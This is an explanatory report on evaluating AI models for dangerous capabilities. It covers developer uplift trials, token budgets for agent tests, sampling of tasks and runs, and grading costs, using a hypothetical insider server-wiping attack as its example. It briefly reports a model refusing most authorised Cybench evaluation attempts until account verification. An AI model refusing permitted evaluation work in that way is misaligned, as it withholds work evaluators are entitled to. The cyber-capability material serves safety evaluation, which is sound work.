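A trial becomes unreliable if people refuse to be in the comparison group. METR (2026) reports this problem in its research on programmers. In early 2025, it found that experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on their tasks when they could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). In August 2025, it began a second trial with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks from their own projects. It randomly assigned each task to either allow or forbid AI use.

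In METR's follow-up trial, the ten developers who returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks they probably understate the time saved. Some developers declined because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do unaided. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which made declining easier.

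Random assignment cannot correct for tasks that never enter the trial. A developer might have eight tasks that each take ten hours without AI and nine with it, and two that each take 20 hours without AI and two with it. Over all ten tasks, AI reduces the time from 120 hours to 76, a saving of 37%. If the developer withholds the two longer tasks, METR would measure a saving of 10%.

Timing tasks also became harder because some developers worked on something else while an agent was running. METR now plans to explore six other approaches: shorter and more intensive trials, possibly with higher pay; observation of ordinary work; questionnaires; tasks that the researchers choose; tests of agents alone; and random assignment of developers instead of tasks. Randomizing developers would stop them from withholding particular tasks, but even more people might refuse to join, and the trial would have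 less statistical power. Having researchers choose the tasks solves the same problem but makes the study less realistic.

Observing ordinary work avoids refusals but provides no random comparison group. Kwa (2026), writing for METR, starts from Anthropic's report that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. He infers that coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' output, and notes that others at METR disagree. The inference assumes that each line of code is as good and as concise as before. There is some reason to doubt this, because developers in METR's own trial reported that the quality of their work differed with and without AI.

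### Are slow trials still worth running?

Hong and colleagues began their trial in June 2025 and published it in February 2026. By then, Anthropic had moved from Claude Opus 4 to Opus 4.6. Two newer models came out during the trial, and the team gave them to the AI group on August 7 and August 18, a few days before the end. This kept access realistic, but the trial therefore measured the effect of a changing set of models. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends fixing the version instead. Researchers cannot always do so, because the developer may change a model without telling them. One interviewee told Paskov and colleagues that a model began to refuse more requests while their team was designing its study.

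Evaluators can't rerun a trial on the next model as they could a benchmark, because each repetition needs new participants. Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that laboratory trials are not viable for every release. They would prefer one or more large trials, perhaps paid for by a consortium, to find out exactly where AI helps. Evaluators could then build benchmarks for those points and run them on every new model.

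This is the best argument for a slow trial. The model may be obsolete when the results appear, but the relationship between a cheap test and what people achieve may last longer. Suppose the company runs its developer trial on two models that it has already released. The agent alone attacks successfully in 20% of attempts with the first model and 40% with the second, and developers who use these models succeed 10% and 15% of the time. A line through the two points is:

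developers' success rate = 5% + 0.25 × agent's success rate

If a new model's agent scores 30%, the line predicts a rate of 12.5% for developers. With 430 people using each model, sampling error is about 2 percentage points in either direction. For an agent score of 60%, the line predicts 20%, but the range widens to 13% to 27% because the company has to extrapolate. A line fits any two data points perfectly, so the company would need a third trial to test whether the relationship is linear.

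Such a calibration can also go out of date, because people get better at using AI and a new model might help in ways that the old ones did not, such as by watching a user's work through a camera. One researcher whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed distinguishes how well people use a model now from how well they will use it a few years after its release. A company that plans to publish a model's weights needs to know how well people will use it later, because it cannot withdraw the model once the weights are public. It could recruit more practised users or train participants for longer, though neither fully reproduces years of experience.

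Reusing the comparison group from an earlier trial would halve the number of new participants. The company would have to assume that the new recruits resemble the old ones and that people without the model have no better tools than before. The second assumption is already doubtful because search engines now include AI answers, which Hong and colleagues had to block.

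## How much computing should the model be allowed per task?

Most teams cannot afford a trial with people, so they test an agent alone and have to decide when to stop each attempt. In the insider test, the company stops the agent after 2 million tokens. An agent that would have wiped the server after 3 million tokens counts as a failure, just like one that would never have managed it.

An agent's score depends on how many tokens it is allowed to use. If the share of successful attempts is still rising with token use at the limit, the score is a lower bound on what the same model could do in the same scaffold with more tokens. If the share has levelled off, more tokens would add little, although a better scaffold might still raise the score.

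In March 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and Irregular published AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. In AISI's tests, success rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. AISI illustrates the danger with a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and 30% of the time at 50 million. That is 4.6 doublings, or 5.4 points for each:

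*S*(*t*) = 5% + 5.4% × log₂(*t* / 2 million)

This curve crosses the company's 10% threshold at about 3.8 million tokens. If the company stopped testing at 2 million, it would clear a model that crosses the threshold with less than twice that budget.

### How much do larger budgets change scores?

The broadest evidence comes from *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, by McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at AISI. They ran six OpenAI and Anthropic models on five benchmarks, then added earlier results from two of AISI's cyber tests, for a total of seven benchmarks and 12 models. In the main experiment, each model made ten attempts at each task, five with feedback on whether each answer was correct and five without.

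The budgets ranged from 5 million to 30 million tokens per attempt and reached 100 million in the cyber tests. All the models in the main experiment used the same simple scaffold. When an attempt grew too long for the model to read at once, it replaced the earlier part with a summary, a technique called compaction. The model could also submit an answer, reconsider and submit again.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Average gain from a larger budget, in points | Success with one long attempt | Success with ten short attempts |
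|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Expert-level mathematics | 11.7 (1 million to 10 million tokens) | 62.5% | 65.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions from many fields | 11.9 (64,000 to 5 million) | 41.7% | 60.6% |
| TerminalBench | Jobs on a computer's command line | 1.3 (7.3 million to 10 million) | 65.7% | 72.0% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Changes to real software projects | 0.3 (16 million to 30 million) | 67.3% | 70.1% |
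| HealthBench | Medical conversations | 0.3 (16,000 to 10 million) | 50.1% | 78.4% |

The third column starts from the largest budget that evaluators typically use for each benchmark. The last two columns compare ways to spend the same total number of tokens.

AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary of this research, gives figures that look much larger. It reports a gain of about 25% on the two software benchmarks between 1 million and 10 million tokens, and about 22% on Humanity's Last Exam with up to 5 million. AISI does not state whether these are percentage points or relative gains. They are probably relative, because McFadyen and colleagues found an average gain of only 11.9 points on Humanity's Last Exam across a very wide range of budgets. A 22% relative gain ending at their average score of 41.7% would be about 7.5 points. If the software gain is also relative, it is about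 13 points.

The software gain is still much larger than the 1.3 and 0.3 points in the table because it starts from a smaller budget. For TerminalBench, the table starts at 7.3 million tokens, an estimate of what models use in 3.3 hours, the longest time limit on any task. The median limit is 15 minutes, so evaluators who follow the published rules stop most tasks much earlier.

In AISI's suite of 71 narrow cyber tasks, models solved about 8% of the tasks only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more, and some took up to 50 million. No model with a budget below 30 million tokens finished The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert about 20 hours.

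AISI also estimated time horizons at an 80% success rate. For the leading models on cyber tasks, the estimate rises from about 2 hours at 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours at 50 million. Across the past year's models, the trend is about 60% steeper at the larger budget. According to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*, the horizon doubles every 67 to 91 days at 2.5 million tokens and every 40 to 50 days at 50 million.

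The trend is steeper because newer models make better use of extra tokens. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models solved harder tasks and succeeded more consistently, but did not always use fewer tokens. A small budget may therefore hide much of the difference between a new model and an older one, which is a problem for relative assessments.

A low limit affects long tasks most. AISI compared the time a skilled person needs with the fewest tokens any agent used to solve the task, for 211 software tasks and 78 cyber tasks. The tokens needed rose with human time, from thousands for a one-minute task to millions for an hour-long task and billions for a week-long one. AISI also fitted a power law with an exponent of 0.7 to 1.0. If the exponent applies to human time, an hour-long task needs only 18 to 60 times as many tokens as a one-minute task, less than the round figures suggest. Individual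 tasks vary widely around the trend, so it is only good for a first guess at a budget.

### One long attempt or several short ones?

If short attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If an agent has a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens, 25 attempts of that length have a 72% chance of producing at least one success, compared with 30% for a single attempt using the same 50 million tokens in the earlier example. But if the 5% means that the agent always succeeds on one of the 20 networks and never on the others, repeating the short attempts does not improve the results on any network.

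Short attempts helped most on the two question benchmarks, where the model can start again without losing work. They helped much less on software and tool-using tasks, because each attempt needs many tokens before it makes progress. On SWE-Bench Pro, ten short attempts did better than one long one only when the total budget reached 23 to 30 million tokens. On FrontierMath, three of the four newest models did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one. The insider attack resembles the tool-using tasks, so the company should start with long attempts.

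Counting a task as solved if any attempt succeeds also assumes that the user can recognise the successful attempt. An attacker can see that a server is down, but a patient given ten different medical answers may not know which to trust.

### Where do more tokens help little?

All six models' scores on HealthBench levelled off within 16,000 tokens. AISI suggests that extra computation helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an exploit.

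The large gain from ten short attempts on HealthBench seems to contradict this, but some of it may come from scoring errors. A language model graded the answers, and McFadyen and colleagues compared its scores with those of two stronger models. On a scale of about 0 to 1, it scored 17% of answers too high by more than 0.2 and 18% too low by more than 0.2. They argue that the errors cancel out on average. However, a task counted as solved if any of the ten attempts passed, so one score that was too high could turn a failure into a success, while one that was too low often made no difference.

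More computation can also make the final answer worse. The curve *S*(*t*) cannot show this because it counts an attempt as a success once it has succeeded at any point. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer, scores fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then made it worse. McFadyen and colleagues also cite work by Gema and colleagues and by Laban and colleagues in which longer runs reduced performance. In the insider test, counting any success is fair because wiping a server is permanent.

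*Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, July 2026) compared AI agents' performance on cyber attack and defence. The attack test, Cybench, has 39 hacking challenges, and the defence test has 31 questions about two simulated incidents, which the agent investigates by searching security logs. When the spending limit on Cybench rose from $0.80 to $2.10 per challenge, Claude Opus 4.8's score rose from 55.6% to 74.4% and DeepSeek v4 Flash's from 76.1% to 86.3%. On the defence test, doubling DeepSeek v4 Flash's limit from $2.10 to $4.20 raised its score only from 73.0% to 73.9%.

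This is weaker evidence of a general difference than it first appears. GPT-5.5 gained 6.9 points on the defence test when its spending limit rose above $0.80, but only 2.6 on Cybench. DeepSeek v4 Flash also had a limit of 250 messages, which it reached in 14 of 93 attempts at the higher budget, so the message limit may explain some of its plateau. The defence questions are also old and public. Claude Opus 4.8 earned half the points without access to the logs, so it had probably seen some of the answers in training, and recalling an answer takes few tokens. Kassianik and colleagues do not claim that spending never helps defenders.

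### How should a team set the budget?

The cost of computing is rarely a good reason to set a low limit for a major release decision. At the prices used earlier, raising the insider test from 2 million to 50 million tokens per attempt increases the cost of 100 attempts from $425 to about $10,600 with GPT-5, and from $4,200 to $105,000 with Claude Opus 4.1. In the earlier example, each ten-point increase in the share of dangerous models caught was worth about $920,000. Even the Claude Opus 4.1 increase is therefore worth the money if it raises that share by just over one point.

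These figures assume that every attempt uses its whole budget at full price. AISI's cyber runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60.

Evaluators use several rules to set the limit, which can produce very different results. The table shows the limits that four of them produce for the insider test. These are based on the curve above, GPT-5's price of about $2.13 per million tokens, and two assumptions: a professional would need a day for the attack, at $100 an hour, and the insider has $1,000 for ten attempts.

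| Rule | Budget per attempt | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest cost per success | 3 million tokens | Can stop long before the model reaches its best performance |
| What a realistic attacker would spend | 47 million | Depends on a guess about the attacker, and becomes outdated as prices fall |
| Where the curve flattens | More than 50 million | May be beyond what the team can run |
| Twice the cost of human labour | 750 million | Assumes that the attacker could hire a person instead |

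AISI and Irregular suggest looking for the budget with the lowest cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. A very small budget produces few successes, while a very large one is partly spent on attempts that have already gone wrong. This method is sensible for judging whether an attack is cheap enough to be attractive, but it is a poor guide to a capability threshold. In the insider example, cost per success is lowest at about 3 million tokens, where the agent succeeds only 8% of the time. The company would conclude that the model was below the 10% threshold, although it succeeds 30% of the time at 50 million tokens.

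METR's 2024 protocol used the labour rule. The rule gives longer tasks larger budgets, which fits the finding that they need more tokens. The reasoning is that nobody would pay for an agent that costs far more than a person. That makes sense for ordinary software work, but an insider with a grudge cannot easily hire a professional saboteur, and might pay more for an agent than a person would normally charge.

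To check whether the curve has flattened, McFadyen and colleagues measure how much it rises over the last doubling and convert this to points per tenfold increase:

*g* = [*S*(limit) − *S*(limit/2)] / log₁₀ 2

The curve counts as nearly flat if *g* is below 1. By this measure, all ten models were still improving on AISI's narrow cyber tasks at 50 million tokens. AISI is developing a similar rule to find the minimum informative budget, the amount of computation beyond which the model solves no new tasks.

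A small test cannot reliably show that a curve is flat. Suppose 92 of the company's 100 attempts have not succeeded by 25 million tokens, and none of those 92 succeeds by 50 million. The measured *g* is zero. But even if the attempts are independent, the true success rate for such attempts could be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence, and *g* could be as high as about 10. The curve may also level off because the team set a time limit, or because the agent keeps repeating the same wrong answer.

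Kassianik and colleagues favour realistic spending limits. These are right for a company choosing a security tool, because the company wants to know what its money will buy. In an evaluation of a dangerous capability, the limit should reflect the budget of the best-funded attacker who matters to the decision, and the prices expected while the decision is in force.

Evaluators can report results for several budgets with almost no extra computing, because they can take the results for smaller budgets from the transcripts of the longest runs. The company could run the insider test with 50 million tokens and also report success at 2 million and 10 million. The smaller figures may be slightly too low, since an agent that knew it had only 2 million tokens might work faster. Kassianik and colleagues, for example, did not tell their agents about the spending limit. Of the 61 published sources that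 McFadyen and colleagues checked, 42 gave no token budget at all.

Even with a curve, the company has to choose, before it sees the results, the budget at which it will compare performance with the 10% threshold. The realistic attacker's 47 million tokens would be a reasonable choice, plus a safety margin if the curve is still rising at that point.

### Can cheaper runs predict expensive ones?

The simplest forecast extends the logarithmic curve. Suppose six of 100 attempts succeed within 2 million tokens and ten succeed within 8 million. The success rate rises two percentage points per doubling of tokens, so it would reach about 15% at 50 million. However, this slope depends on only four extra successes. A 95% interval for that count gives forecasts from about 11% to 24%, even if the 10% rate at 8 million tokens is treated as exact.

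The bigger problem is that the curve may change shape. If a task takes at least 10 million tokens to solve, runs with smaller budgets will all fail, and those failures look the same as failures on an impossible task. The company also cannot safely use an older model's slope. On AISI's cyber tasks, newer models almost always gained more from each tenfold increase in tokens, so the forecast would probably be too low.

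A forecast can also be too high, because gains from more computing can level off. In an example from Stanford lecture slides (2026), the score of Google's Minerva model on a mathematics benchmark rose from 33.6% to 50.3% when researchers generated many answers and took the most common one, but the gain levelled off before 100 answers. *Humans Still Beat AI in the Long Horizon* reports that agents stopped improving within 24 hours on a programming contest where the best people kept improving for two weeks.

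AISI says it is working on forecasting methods, but still lists the problem as an open question. For now, it is safer to measure a random sample of long runs. In the original example, 95 of 100 attempts fail at 2 million tokens. The company could save their state, pick 20 at random and let them continue to 50 million. If five of the 20 succeed, the estimated success rate is:

5% + 95% × 5/20 = 29%

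The 95% interval is wide, from about 13% to 52%, but all of it is above the 10% threshold. Continuing 20 attempts would cost about $2,000 with GPT-5, compared with $9,700 for all 95. If none of the 20 succeeded, the true rate could still be as high as about 18%, so the company would need to continue more attempts before it could clear the model.

### What if the longest runs take longer than the time before release?

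In his 2026 conference talk *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown argues that single scores hide trends that matter for safety, because longer reasoning, scaffolds and teams of agents all raise performance as models use more computation. He proposes that evaluators plot performance against computation. He also wants developers to update their preparedness frameworks, the policies that set out which capabilities require safeguards, to cover realistic use with large amounts of computation.

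The longest runs that customers or attackers will pay for may not finish before the company has to decide whether to release the model. MirrorCode tests whether agents can rebuild existing programs from scratch. AISI reports that a recent model used up to 1 billion tokens on this test to make progress on work that would take an engineer weeks. If a tenth of those tokens are output and the model writes 50 a second, the run takes about 23 days. Under the same assumptions, a run of 50 million tokens takes a little over a day.

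More money does not necessarily make a long attempt finish sooner. The company can run 100 attempts at once, but it cannot start the second week of an attempt before the first week is over. Splitting the work among several agents may help, but it changes the scaffold and may raise or lower the success rate.

The company could begin the longest runs on an earlier version of the model, if it assumes later training will add little dangerous ability. Or it could release the model to a few customers, keep the runs going, and widen access only if the model shows no dangerous ability in them. Neither approach works well for a model with public weights, which the company cannot withdraw.

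### When is elicitation a better use of money?

More tokens help only an agent that is still making progress. Transcripts of failed attempts show whether it is. On TerminalBench, about a third of the attempts without feedback ran out of tokens, so a higher limit might have produced more successes. On HealthBench, every attempt without feedback ended because the model kept giving much the same answer, so a new prompt or a fresh start would help more than extra tokens.

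A simple change to the scaffold can help more than a large budget. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting the model answer repeatedly raised its score by 25.2 points when it was told whether each answer was correct, but by only 9.3 points when it was not. An insider can find out whether an attack has worked, so the company should let its agent check whether the server is still running. Compaction also matters, because without it an agent may fill its context window long before it reaches 50 million tokens.

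A larger token budget does not help when a model refuses the task. In the first Cybench run by Kassianik and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 106 of 117 attempts and scored 9.4%. After OpenAI verified their account, the same model scored 87.2%. Other conditions may have changed between the two runs, but a larger budget is very unlikely to have closed a gap that large.

When either more tokens or more engineering would help, the cheaper choice depends on how much the team already spends on computation. Suppose two engineers could raise the success rate by ten points in a week, at a cost of $8,000. On the insider curve, the same gain takes about 3.6 times as many tokens. That would add about $1,100 to the GPT-5 bill if the team starts from 2 million tokens per attempt, and about $28,000 if it starts from 50 million. The two options cost the same at a starting point of about 14 million tokens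 per attempt, and more tokens are the cheaper option only below that.

The company can't know whether a week of engineering will add ten points, but it can try each change on a few practice networks first. A better scaffold may also help with the next model, whereas the company has to buy tokens again for every test.

Fine-tuning usually takes more preparation than writing a new prompt, because the team needs training examples as well as separate practice tasks. It makes the most sense when transcripts show that the model understands the attack but repeatedly misuses a tool, or when attackers will be able to fine-tune the model themselves. A company that plans to publish the weights should therefore budget for fine-tuning even if prompting already produces a good score.

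## How few tasks and repeated runs are enough?

Once the company has set a token budget for each attempt, it must decide how many networks to build and how many times the model should attempt each one. More of either makes the result more precise, but a new network costs far more than another attempt.

### More tasks or more runs?

Suppose a test has *n* tasks, chosen at random from all the tasks that matter, and the model attempts each one *m* times. The average score can be wrong because the chosen tasks happen to be unusually easy or hard, or because the model happens to be lucky or unlucky on some attempts. Let *B* be the variance between tasks, which measures how much the model's true success rate differs from one task to the next. Let *W* be the variance between runs of the same task, averaged over the tasks. Then:

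variance of the average score = *B*/*n* + *W*/(*nm*)

The square root of this variance is the standard error, and a 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the score. Extra runs shrink only the second term. With 20 tasks, a variance of *B*/20 would remain even if the model attempted each task a million times.

Let *C* be the cost of making one task and *R* the cost of one run. A budget of *T* dollars then pays for *T*/(*C* + *Rm*) tasks, and the variance becomes:

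(*B* + *W*/*m*)(*C* + *Rm*) / *T*

Multiplying out the brackets gives one term that rises with the number of runs, *BRm*, and one that falls, *WC*/*m*. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, so the best number of runs per task is:

*m* = √((*C*/*R*) × (*W*/*B*))

If a task costs $400 to make, a run costs $10, *B* is 0.16 and *W* is 0.06, the formula gives √15, or about four runs per task. Each task with its runs then costs $440, so $22,000 buys 50 tasks. The standard error is √(0.16/50 + 0.06/200), or about 0.06.

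| Runs per task | Tasks that $22,000 buys | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53 | 0.064 |
| 4 | 50 | 0.059 |
| 10 | 44 | 0.061 |
| 40 | 27 | 0.077 |

The error changes little between one run and ten, so rough guesses at *B* and *W* are good enough. For a pass-or-fail test, *B* and *W* must add up to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the overall success rate.

If the tasks already exist, however, *C* is zero, and the team should run each task only once. With $2,000 for 200 runs, one run on each of 200 tasks gives a standard error of 0.033, while ten runs on each of 20 tasks give 0.091. The team can still calculate the standard error from single runs, because results vary from task to task, but it cannot tell how much of that variation is due to chance.

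In the insider test, each network costs $4,800 to build and check, and each attempt with GPT-5 costs about $54, mostly for reading the transcript. Suppose the true success rate is 10%, *B* is 0.03 and *W* is 0.06. Five attempts on each of 20 networks then give a standard error of 4.6 percentage points, compared with 3 points if all 100 attempts were independent, so the 100 attempts give only as much precision as about 43 independent ones. The best number of attempts per network is about 13 if the company tests a single model, but only four if ten models share the cost of the networks. A larger token budget makes each attempt more expensive, which lowers the best number.

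Repeated runs are necessary when the decision depends on consistency. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* reports that an agent's score on τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, can fall from 60% on a single run to 25% when the agent has to succeed in all eight runs of a task. If every task were equally hard and the runs were independent, the eight-run score would be below 2%. The agent must therefore have been reliable on some tasks and poor on others, which a single run of each task could not show.

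The variance formula also assumes that the tasks are independent samples. If one engineer builds every network from the same template, a model that exploits a quirk of the template will do well on all of them. Let *ρ* be the average correlation that such similarities create between results on different tasks. Then *n* tasks are worth only this many independent ones:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

If *ρ* is 0.01, 100 tasks give about as much information as 50 independent tasks, and 1,000 give about as much as 91. No number of tasks can give more information than 100 independent ones. The team usually cannot measure such a small correlation in a pilot, but it can reduce the problem by having several people build different kinds of network.

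### What does a series of failures rule out?

If a model succeeds at rate *p*, the chance that *n* independent attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which this chance is 5%. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and that of 1 − *p* is about −*p* when *p* is small, the limit is:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If all 100 attempts fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 3%. That upper limit falls to 1% after 300 straight failures and to 0.1% after 3,000. Running 3,000 attempts would cost the company about $163,000 at $54 per attempt. A single success in 100 attempts raises the limit from 3% to about 4.7%.

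The company has to be careful about what it counts as *n*. If the model either always succeeds or always fails on a given network, five attempts on each of 20 networks provide only 20 independent results. If all of them are failures, the upper limit is 14%, which is above the 10% threshold, whereas 100 independent failures would give a limit of 3%. The company would need 29 networks without a success to bring the limit below 10%, however many times it ran each one. Attempts on the same network are probably only partly correlated, but the company can only be sure of reducing the upper limit if it adds networks.

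### Which questions give the most information?

Teams that use existing tasks can also save money by choosing the most informative ones. The usual tool is item response theory, which researchers developed for human exams. It estimates each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty on the same scale. In a common version, the probability of a correct answer is:

*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*α*(*θ* − *δ*)))

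Here *θ* is the model's ability, *δ* is the question's difficulty, and *α* measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly.

The information that one question provides about ability is *α*²*p*(1 − *p*), which is highest when the model has an even chance of answering correctly. A question that it answers correctly 5% of the time provides less than a fifth as much, because the model was almost certain to fail. The information from separate questions adds up, and the variance of an unbiased estimate of ability is at least one divided by the total.

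To use the formula, evaluators need a grid of right and wrong answers from many models. They then find the model abilities and question difficulties that make this grid most probable. *Learning*, a textbook chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab, explains two limits of this method. The data determine only the difference between ability and difficulty, so evaluators often set zero at the average ability of the models in the sample. An ability of 1 therefore does not correspond to a fixed level of danger, and the company would have to translate it back into a success rate on its networks. The method also assumes local independence, which means that once ability and difficulty are known, a model's answer to one question does not help predict its answer to another.

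Early efforts to shrink question benchmarks were very successful. HELM, a 2022 collection of tests, cost roughly $100,000 to run on 30 models. According to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*, Perlitz and colleagues found in 2023 that they could cut HELM's computation by a factor of 100 to 200 and keep nearly the same ranking of models. Two other methods from the period, Anchor Points and tinyBenchmarks, group questions that models tend to get right or wrong together, then keep a typical question from each group. tinyBenchmarks reduced MMLU, a general-knowledge test, from 14,000 questions to 100 with an error of about 2%.

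### Why do agent tests save less?

The article's figure for agents is a reduction in tasks by a factor of only 2 to 3.5. A benchmark of 14,000 questions contains much repetition, but many agent benchmarks have only a few dozen or a few hundred tasks, so there is less repetition to remove. Each remaining task still needs a long run, and its result depends partly on chance. Results also depend on the scaffold, so a subset that works for today's scaffolds may fail for the next one.

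The article takes its figure from *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, which tested the rule of keeping only tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier attempts solved. Item response theory predicts that these tasks are the most informative. The tests covered eight benchmarks and 33 scaffolds, and the rule never used results from the agents whose ranking was being predicted. On the seven benchmarks where the rule was usable, it removed 44% to 70% of the tasks. This is a 1.8- to 3.3-fold reduction, slightly less than the article's figure.

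The shortened tests ranked agents much as the full tests did, with average correlations between 0.93 and 0.95 whether the rule was used to predict a single agent, agents in a new scaffold or agents that joined the leaderboard later. Choosing tasks at random was much less reliable. On Online Mind2Web, the web-browsing benchmark, the correlation ranged from 0.54 to 0.96 depending on which tasks were drawn. Keeping only the hardest tasks was worse still, because almost every agent failed them.

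Predicting agents' scores was much harder than ranking them. When researchers left out one agent at a time, the best subset of tasks for each benchmark explained an average of 90% of the variation in full scores. For agents in a new scaffold, the average fell to 65%. On Online Mind2Web, the predictions for a new scaffold were worse than giving every agent the average score, although the ranking correlation stayed above 0.90.

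The lite version of ALE-Bench raised the same problem for thresholds, and a new kind of model makes it worse. Suppose a benchmark has 40 easy tasks, 30 medium ones and 30 hard ones that no earlier model could do, and the company restricts any model that scores 60% or more. An ordinary new model solves all the easy tasks, half of the medium ones and none of the hard ones, so it scores 55%. A new kind of model does equally well on the easy and medium tasks but also solves 12 hard ones, so it scores 67%. On a shortened test with only the medium tasks, both models would score 50%, and the company would not find out that the second one can solve hard tasks.

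The rule is also unusable for most new tests of dangerous capabilities. It needs results from at least five to ten earlier agents, and about 15 for a stable choice of tasks. If nearly all earlier models failed the insider test, no network would have a pass rate between 30% and 70%. In SciCode, a scientific programming benchmark, only four of 65 tasks were in that range. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* itself advises against using the rule for claims about absolute capability, and recommends a full run after any large jump in performance.

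### Choosing each question after the last answer

An adaptive test chooses each question based on the answers so far, which avoids wasting questions that are far too easy or too hard for the model. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues, 2026) also takes into account the price of each question, which varies widely. With GPT-4o, an average question from a set about faulty tables costs 60 times as much as one about world religions.

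Krumdick and colleagues collected the answers of 65 models to 109,564 questions from 163 tasks. They used 55 of the models to fit a version of item response theory with one general ability and several narrower ones, then tested the method on the other ten, and repeated this with 20 random splits. For each test model, the procedure works as follows:

1. For every available question, calculate how much the answer should improve predictions of the model's performance on other tasks.
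2. Divide this by the average number of tokens that earlier models used on the question.
3. Ask the question with the highest ratio, update the estimate of the model's abilities, and repeat.

The aim was to predict scores on 112 tasks that the test model had never attempted. The method needed about 141,000 tokens to bring the average error below 7 percentage points without the second step, but only 22,000 with it, about 85% fewer. Randomly chosen questions needed almost 400,000 tokens. Choosing the questions that used the fewest tokens did not work, because they provided too little information.

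The saving is large as a percentage but amounts to very little money. At the GPT-5 price used earlier, using 119,000 fewer tokens saves about 25 cents. By comparison, a single attempt at the insider test uses 2 million tokens. The method makes more sense for a developer that tests a model repeatedly during training. The Pythia project, for example, released 2,464 saved versions of its models, and Perlitz and colleagues warned that testing so many could cost more than training them.

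An average error of 7 points is also too large for a 10% threshold, and the error on a single task may be much larger. The main experiment left out reasoning models, although a preliminary analysis suggested that the method would work for them. Krumdick and colleagues split the models at random rather than by release date, so the method could use newer models' scores to predict those of older ones. A company testing its next model has to predict the new model's scores from those of older models. The experiment also used only questions with right and wrong answers, so it does not show that the method would work for long agent tasks.

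### When is the expensive grader worth paying?

In the insider test, paying an expert to spend half an hour reviewing a transcript costs $50, which is more than most attempts cost. The earlier method for correcting an automatic score used a sample of expert grades. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2025) works out how large that sample should be.

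In their method, a cheap grader scores every attempt, and an expensive grader also scores a random share. The estimate is the cheap grader's average score plus a correction. Each attempt with both grades contributes to the correction its expensive grade minus its cheap grade, divided by the chance that it was chosen for expensive grading. If that chance is one in ten, each difference is multiplied by ten to account for the attempts that got only the cheap grade. The estimate is then right on average even if the cheap grader is biased.

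Let *g* and *h* be the costs of a cheap and an expensive grade, *v* the variance of the expensive grades, and *e* the average squared difference between the two graders. The best share to send to the expensive grader is:

√((*g*/*h*) × *e*/(*v* − *e*))

The best share of attempts for experts to grade, like the best number of runs per task, depends on the square root of a ratio of costs. Suppose a cheap grade costs $0.50 and an expert grade costs $50, the model succeeds in 30% of attempts, and the two grades differ on 5% of attempts. For pass-or-fail grades, *e* is the rate of disagreement, 0.05, and *v* is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The experts should grade about 6% of attempts, which gives the company the same precision for a third of what it would pay experts to grade everything.

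However, this plan needs about five times as many attempts, and the theory treats attempts as free. The company can correct for this by adding the cost of an attempt to the cost of a cheap grade. The method then saves more when attempts are cheap relative to expert grading. At $4.25 per attempt with GPT-5, experts should grade about 17% of the answers, and the total saving is 47%. At $42 per attempt with Claude Opus 4.1, they should grade about half, and the saving is only 9%.

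It also requires a cheap grader that is accurate enough. If *e* is larger than *vh*/(*g* + *h*), the experts should grade every attempt. This happens easily when success is rare. At a success rate of 3%, *v* is only 0.029, so a grader that is wrong 5% of the time does not help. A company that hopes to rule out a capability is usually in this position.

Angelopoulos and colleagues also describe an active version, which sends the expensive grader more of the cases where the cheap grader is uncertain. They tested it by estimating how often GPT-4 answers people's questions better than Claude 2.1. The cheap grader was a small Gemma model, and the expensive one was a majority vote of ten judgements by Gemini 1.5 Flash. To keep the typical error to 5 percentage points, the method needed about 40% of the budget required when using only the expensive grader. On a subset of the easiest and hardest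 cases, it needed about 50%.

These results relied on data from other model comparisons to set the shares. The gain was smaller when Angelopoulos and colleagues had to learn the shares from 200 fully graded examples. The active version also depends on knowing where the cheap grader is likely to be wrong, and on some datasets it did little better than a fixed share. A team without related data should therefore start with the fixed share.

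### Stopping once the estimate is precise

A team can also leave the number of runs open and stop when it has enough data. In August 2026, AISI released optstop, a free tool that does this automatically. Pilditch (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, explains how it works. After each batch of results, the tool updates a statistical model of how success varies between and within tasks, then calculates a credible interval, the range that probably contains the true success rate. It stops testing when this interval is narrower than a chosen width, such as 5 percentage points, or when more data no longer narrow it. It can apply these rules to repeated runs of one task or to a group of tasks.

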